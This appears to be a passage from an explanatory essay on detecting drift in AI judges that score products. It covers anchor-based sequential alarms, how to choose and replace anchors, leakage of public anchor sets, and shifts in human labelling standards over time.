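*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds an automatic alarm around this idea for companies that have a judge score their AI product continuously and alert staff when the scores drop. A drop could mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter, so Li adds a second alarm that depends only on anchors. In the main experiments, the software picked one of 200 anchors at random after every fifth answer and had the judge score it again. The experiments used ratings of helpfulness and of summaries, not harm, so higher scores mean better answers.

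The anchor alarm tracks the gap between the judge and the human labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The baseline, g₀, is the original judge's average g over all the anchors, so a judge that has always been more generous than people triggers an alarm only if its generosity changes.

To detect a change, Li's software places a series of imaginary bets. The stake starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by:

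1 + λ·(g₀ − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the software sets using only earlier anchors. This bet wins if the judge becomes stricter, and a matching bet with the sign reversed wins if it becomes more lenient. While the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if staff check it after every anchor. Li ran ten bets at once, two for each of five qualities, so a threshold of 100 kept the overall risk of a false alarm below 10%.

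Suppose the judge's scores drop by 0.2, which lowers g by 0.1. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by about 1.1, and it passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 answers. (Scores vary between anchors, which slows this down in practice.)

Li says companies usually apply an ordinary significance test to a rolling window of recent gaps and repeat it with every new score. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risk builds up over hundreds of tests. When nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the helpfulness data and 67% on the summaries, compared with 3% for Li's method on both. An older change detector, which Li first tuned on 60 unchanged runs, also raised few false alarms but missed most of the subtle changes.

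### Three possible verdicts

The software combines the two alarms using a guard window, a waiting period of W answers.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | None |
| The anchor alarm goes off alone, before the product alarm, or within W answers after it | Judge |
| The product alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm does not follow within W answers | System |

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a false "judge" verdict is unlikely however long the window is. A false "product" verdict happens when a stricter judge sets off the product alarm long before enough anchors have accumulated to show that the judge changed. A longer window makes this less likely but delays detection of a real decline in the product.

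Li tested two real changes of judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which included the advice "when torn, choose the lower". The table shows how many of 60 runs received the verdict "judge". The runs with the stricter prompt used a window of 300 answers.

| Change of judge | Data | Shift in average scores (0–1 scale) | Only the judge changed | Judge and product both changed | Median delay (answers) |
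|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Helpfulness | −0.01 to +0.07 | 60 | 59 | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | +0.03 to +0.07 | 50 | 50 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | Helpfulness | −0.15 to +0.03 | 57 | 53 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | −0.23 to −0.10 | 60 | 60 | 205 |

(The paper's text claims 240 correct verdicts out of 240 in the last row, but its results show 120.)

With the stricter prompt, the software wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 10 of the 120 helpfulness runs, and in 29 when the window was only 50 answers. It never made this error with the more lenient model, but Li notes that this is partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

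If the judge becomes more lenient, it will give lower harm scores, which would not set off an alarm for rising harm. The anchors may be the only way to detect the change.

The column for runs in which both the judge and the product changed shows the method's main blind spot. In 53 of the 60 helpfulness runs with the stricter prompt, the verdict was "judge" although the product had also got worse. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy. A "judge" verdict doesn't clear the product, so the company still needs to have both judges score the same outputs. The rule will also attribute any later decline to the judge until the company resets the anchor alarm.

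There have to be enough anchors, rescored often enough, for the software to detect a change in the judge before it attributes the shift in scores to the product. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 answers, the software detected the more lenient model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a test with a larger, artificial shift and a short window, it usually attributed the shift to the product. The fuller schedule added about a fifth of the cost of having the main judge score every answer.

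The alarm also tracks only average scores, so it can miss changes in individual scores. The two Gemini models' average scores for correctness differed by 0.008, but the models gave different scores to 30% of the answers. Detecting such changes requires comparing the scores text by text, as in Zhang and Yang's audit.

Li assumes that the human labels remain a valid reference. Aging labels alone cannot cause a false alarm, because the same labels enter both g and g₀ and cancel out of the average change. But they can make a real alarm hard to interpret. If people come to regard a phrase as abusive and the developer updates the judge to match, the alarm will go off because the judge has improved.

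### Which texts make good anchors

Random outputs make poor anchors for rare harms because few of them are harmful or close enough to the threshold for a small change in the judge to matter.

Suppose an evaluator has deliberately chosen many borderline anchors, and the judge then becomes slightly more lenient, lowering the log-odds of a flag by 0.5 for every text.

| Kind of text | Flagged before | Flagged after | Share of anchors | Share of real outputs |
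|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 1.8% | 1.1% | 25% | 97% |
| Borderline | 50.0% | 37.8% | 50% | 2% |
| Clearly harmful | 98.2% | 97.1% | 25% | 1% |

The flag rate drops by 12 percentage points for borderline texts and by about one for the others, so the evaluator can detect the change much sooner with borderline anchors. But the overall flag rate falls by 13% on the anchors (from 50.0% to 43.4%) and by 25% on real outputs (from 3.7% to 2.8%), so the evaluator can't simply apply the anchors' fall to the trend. Weighting each kind of anchor by its share of real outputs solves this, as it does in rescoring.

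Research on exams also supports choosing items from the middle of the scale. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that anchor questions with a narrower range of difficulty than the full exam seemed to work as well as a miniature copy of it. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* shows mathematically that, under several models, medium-difficulty questions are the best choice. Testing specialists still disagree about whether such questions work better than a miniature copy in practice.

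Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of anchor. Some benchmarks rank language models by having a judge compare each model's answers with those of one reference model, also called an anchor. The researchers tried 22 models as the anchor, with five judges and more than 850,000 comparisons. The best and worst models made poor anchors, while those in the middle gave rankings closest to the ranking produced by comparing every pair of models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts could not help rank the others.

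The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Across the five judges, correlation with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors. When the judges compared every pair, the difference between the best and worst judges was 0.18. The study applies to harm anchors only by analogy, but a threat so obvious that every judge flags it is as uninformative as a prompt that o3 always wins. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least useful anchors, which suggests testing candidate texts on a few judges first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that the choice of anchor can't stay fixed, because a middling model becomes a weak one as others improve.

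A harm set still needs some extreme texts, to catch a judge that can no longer tell threats from harmless text such as recipes. An evaluator can use Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech scale, or one like it, to choose anchors at known levels of severity, with more of them near the threshold.

The set should also include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. *DART* (2026) compared a DeepSeek judge with two human annotators on 200 cases of possible harm. The judge flagged 97 cases and the annotators 102, but 15 of the judge's flags were false alarms, and it missed 20 cases the annotators flagged. Many of the false alarms were borderline texts that mentioned a demographic group without clearly doing harm. The judge also often labeled a harm "severe" when people labeled it "moderate", so an anchor set with only yes-or-no labels would miss part of the difference between the judge and people.

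Every type of harm needs its own anchors. *Linking Composite Scores* (2016), a study of exams that measure several skills, warns that an inadequate anchor test is likely to add bias. Li's alarm pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a change in only one. If a judge becomes 0.2 points more lenient about threats only, and threats make up a fifth of the anchors, the average moves by 0.04. Separate alarms for five types of harm would avoid this dilution, but each would have a fifth of the anchors and need a stake of 500 instead of 100 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm.

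Dialects need the same care, because classifiers have wrongly flagged harmless text in African-American English. The set should include ordinary, harmless sentences in each dialect, labelled by people who speak it. In *BiasX* (2023), a study of content moderation, more liberal participants labelled texts more accurately than more conservative ones. But accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct, so an evaluator should record who labelled each anchor.

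The initial selection can't include vocabulary that doesn't exist yet. If a slur first appears in 2028, a judge can miss every use of it while scoring a set from 2026 exactly as before. The anchors would correctly show that the judge hadn't changed, even though its sensitivity to current abuse had fallen.

### Public and secret anchors

Public anchors let outsiders check an evaluator's claims and compare judges on the same texts, but they can also end up in a judge's training data. In one comparison of four toxicity classifiers, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) marks two as trained at least partly on labels from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. Those two classifiers' scores on anchors from Civil Comments would be a poor guide to how they score unfamiliar text.

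A judge that has learned the anchors' labels will agree closely with people on those texts and may still make many mistakes elsewhere. If the previous judge's errors happened to cancel out, Li's alarm would not go off. The evaluator might also conclude that the new judge no longer needs correction.

Secret anchors reduce the risk of leakage, and keeping a public set as well makes leaks easier to spot. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 82% of each set, and its successor agrees on 95% of the public set but only 83% of the secret one. If the two sets are equally difficult, leakage is a likely explanation for the gap. The evaluator should then use the secret set to estimate how much the judge has changed.

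If the anchors are secret, a company could quietly drop any that make its product look bad. To reassure outsiders, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set at the start and release the texts when it retires them, so that others can confirm the set didn't change. Using the set also makes it less secret, because a company with a hosted judge sends its anchors to the provider at every rescoring. The company needs an agreement that the provider won't train on them, unless it runs an open-weight judge on its own machines instead.

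### Labels from the base year or from today

Even a set that never leaks will eventually contain labels that people no longer agree with. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) recorded the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. Most edits changed only punctuation or wording, but in a few cases moderators added rules that would affect their decisions about certain content, so the same post could be acceptable one month and a violation the next.

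The evaluator can keep the anchors' original labels, which keeps the standard fixed, or have people relabel the anchors in each period, which keeps it current. With only a current standard, a developer could halve the number of threats and still report no progress, because people count more things as harmful every year. A product could also repeat a word its readers have come to regard as a slur and still pass as harmless if the evaluator used only the fixed standard.

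Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that a shopper's idea of a ripe banana can reasonably depend on the other bananas in the shop, but a radiologist's idea of a tumour shouldn't widen because tumours have become rare. Instructions for making a weapon are more like the tumour, since their danger doesn't depend on changing attitudes. The harm from insults depends largely on how people take the words, so there is a stronger case for judging them by a current standard.

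Reporting scores under both standards separates changes in the AI's behaviour from changes in norms. The figures in this example are the share of outputs that people judge harmful.

| | 2026 standard | 2029 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 outputs | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2029 outputs | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The product's harm rate fell under both standards, from 2.0% to 1.5% under the old one and from 3.0% to 2.4% under the new one. But a developer who applied each year's own standard would report a rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. The stricter standard added 1.0 percentage point to the old outputs' rate and 0.9 to the new outputs' rate, which more than offset the improvement.

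The 1.5% is the hardest figure to get because labellers in 2029 have to apply the 2026 standard, which they may no longer share. Written guidelines from 2026 help, and the developer can test the labellers on anchors they haven't seen before. If they can reproduce the 2026 labels, they are probably ready to apply the old standard to new outputs. If they can't, the developer can still relabel the saved 2026 outputs and report the fall from 3.0% to 2.4% by the 2029 standard.

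### When harm becomes rare

Labellers' standards can also change because the product improves and harmful outputs become rarer. Levari and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some of the students fewer blue ones. Those students started to call purple dots blue, while students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change their answers.

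The effect persisted in further experiments when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them to do so. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared in judgements closer to harm scoring. People called more of the neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

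Labellers who did the same would hide part of a product's improvement. Suppose clearly harmful outputs fall from 10% to 2% of all outputs while borderline outputs stay at 10%. If labellers count a fifth of the borderline outputs as harmful at first and half of them later, the measured rate falls from 12% to 7%. That is a drop of only 42%, although clearly harmful outputs fell by 80%.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours. The open-science organisation FORRT lists the original study as a candidate for further replication in its *Prevalence-induced concept change*. In a March 2026 comment there, Lukas Röseler reports reproducing the first experiment's results from the original data, but says that a student's unpublished attempt to repeat it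 with online participants failed.

Clearer Thinking also failed to replicate a study extending the effect to judgements of women's body size, in a 2024 test with 201 participants. It doesn't treat this as strong evidence against the effect, because the design it copied showed very few bodies in the range where people were likely to change their judgements.

Feedback may explain some of the differences. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, participants widened their definition of "blue" as blue dots became rare, as in the original study. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they narrowed it and called fewer dots blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes found the same reversal with feedback, but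 people who had already done the task with feedback showed no widening afterwards.

Labellers might therefore understate rare harm if the company corrects them regularly and overstate it if the company never does. None of these experiments tested people who label chatbot outputs for a living, so the size of either effect in that work is unknown.

As a precaution, the company could keep the share of harmful texts that labellers see constant, since the students who saw a constant share didn't shift their standard. If 2% of 1,000 new outputs are harmful, adding 89 clearly harmful anchors would raise the share to 10%. The company would leave these anchors out of the harm rate. It could also mix in borderline anchors and compare their new labels with the old ones to check whether the labellers' standard had shifted.

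Automated raters don't necessarily share this human tendency. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on examples in which one category became rare. The network favoured the common category, recognising 61% of the rare items and nearly all the common ones. It was trained on simulated numbers rather than text, and a large language model may behave differently. But if a classifier retrained on increasingly rare harm behaved like this network while its human labellers widened their definition of harm, their ratings of the anchors would increasingly disagree.

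### Replacing anchors without breaking the series

As anchors leak or go out of date, the evaluator has to replace some of them. For one period, the same judge should score both the old and new anchors.

Suppose that in 2029 the judge scores the old anchors 0.05 above their human labels on average, and the new anchors 0.11 above. Since the same judge scored both sets, the difference of 0.06 comes from the texts or their labels. In 2030, the gap on the new anchors is 0.14, so the judge's scores have shifted by 0.03. An evaluator who had switched to the new anchors without scoring both sets in the same year would have compared 0.14 with 0.05 and reported a shift of 0.09, three times the actual one.

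In practice, an evaluator with 200 anchors might each year:

1. Choose about 40 to retire, because they have leaked, have changed their meaning or have become too easy.
2. Collect 40 new ones that cover recent slang and new types of harm, and have people label them along with some of the old anchors.
3. Have the current judge score all 240.
4. Retire the 40 old anchors, but keep their texts and scores.

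The evaluator shouldn't retire an anchor just because the judge now scores it differently, since that would remove the evidence of drift. But if the scores of a few anchors change while most stay the same, those few texts may have changed in meaning. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes a similar problem with exams whose scores are linked across years by examiners who mark every year. If one or two of many such examiners change, testing staff can treat them as new and rely on the rest. But if there are only four, and two now mark more strictly relative to the others, staff can't tell from the scores whether those two became stricter or the other two more lenient. O'Neill recommends having enough of these examiners to make the unusual ones stand out and checking which have been stable in the past, which is also good advice for anchor texts.

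### One long link or nine short ones

Replacing anchors every year creates a chain of links, and their errors accumulate. Nine independent links with a standard error of 0.05 each give:

√(9 × 0.05²) = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15

After nine years, the 95% margin of error on the change since the base year is about 0.29 points, so the evaluator could not distinguish a real fall of 0.2 from no change. If today's judge instead scores the original anchors and the evaluator compares those scores directly with the base-year scores, there is only one link. With a standard error of 0.05, the margin is about 0.10, and the evaluator could detect a fall of 0.2.

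The direct link stays more precise than the chain even after the set has shrunk. If the standard error depends only on the number of anchors and is 0.05 with 200, it rises to 0.10 with 50, and the direct link remains more precise until fewer than 23 are left. Retiring the oldest 40 each year would use up the original set in five years. If the evaluator replaces texts in only half of the set, the other 100 remain as permanent anchors and give a standard error of about 0.07, no matter how many years have passed since the base year.

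A chain of nine short links can still be better if the original anchors have become misleading. An old insult that the current judge no longer recognises makes the judge look more lenient than it is on today's language. If all 200 anchors survive, the direct link has the smaller typical error as long as this bias stays below about 0.14 points. Above that, the chain is safer, provided its errors are independent. If every replacement shifted the scale by 0.02 points in the same direction, perhaps because each new batch of labellers was slightly stricter than the last, the nine links would add a bias of 0.18 points.
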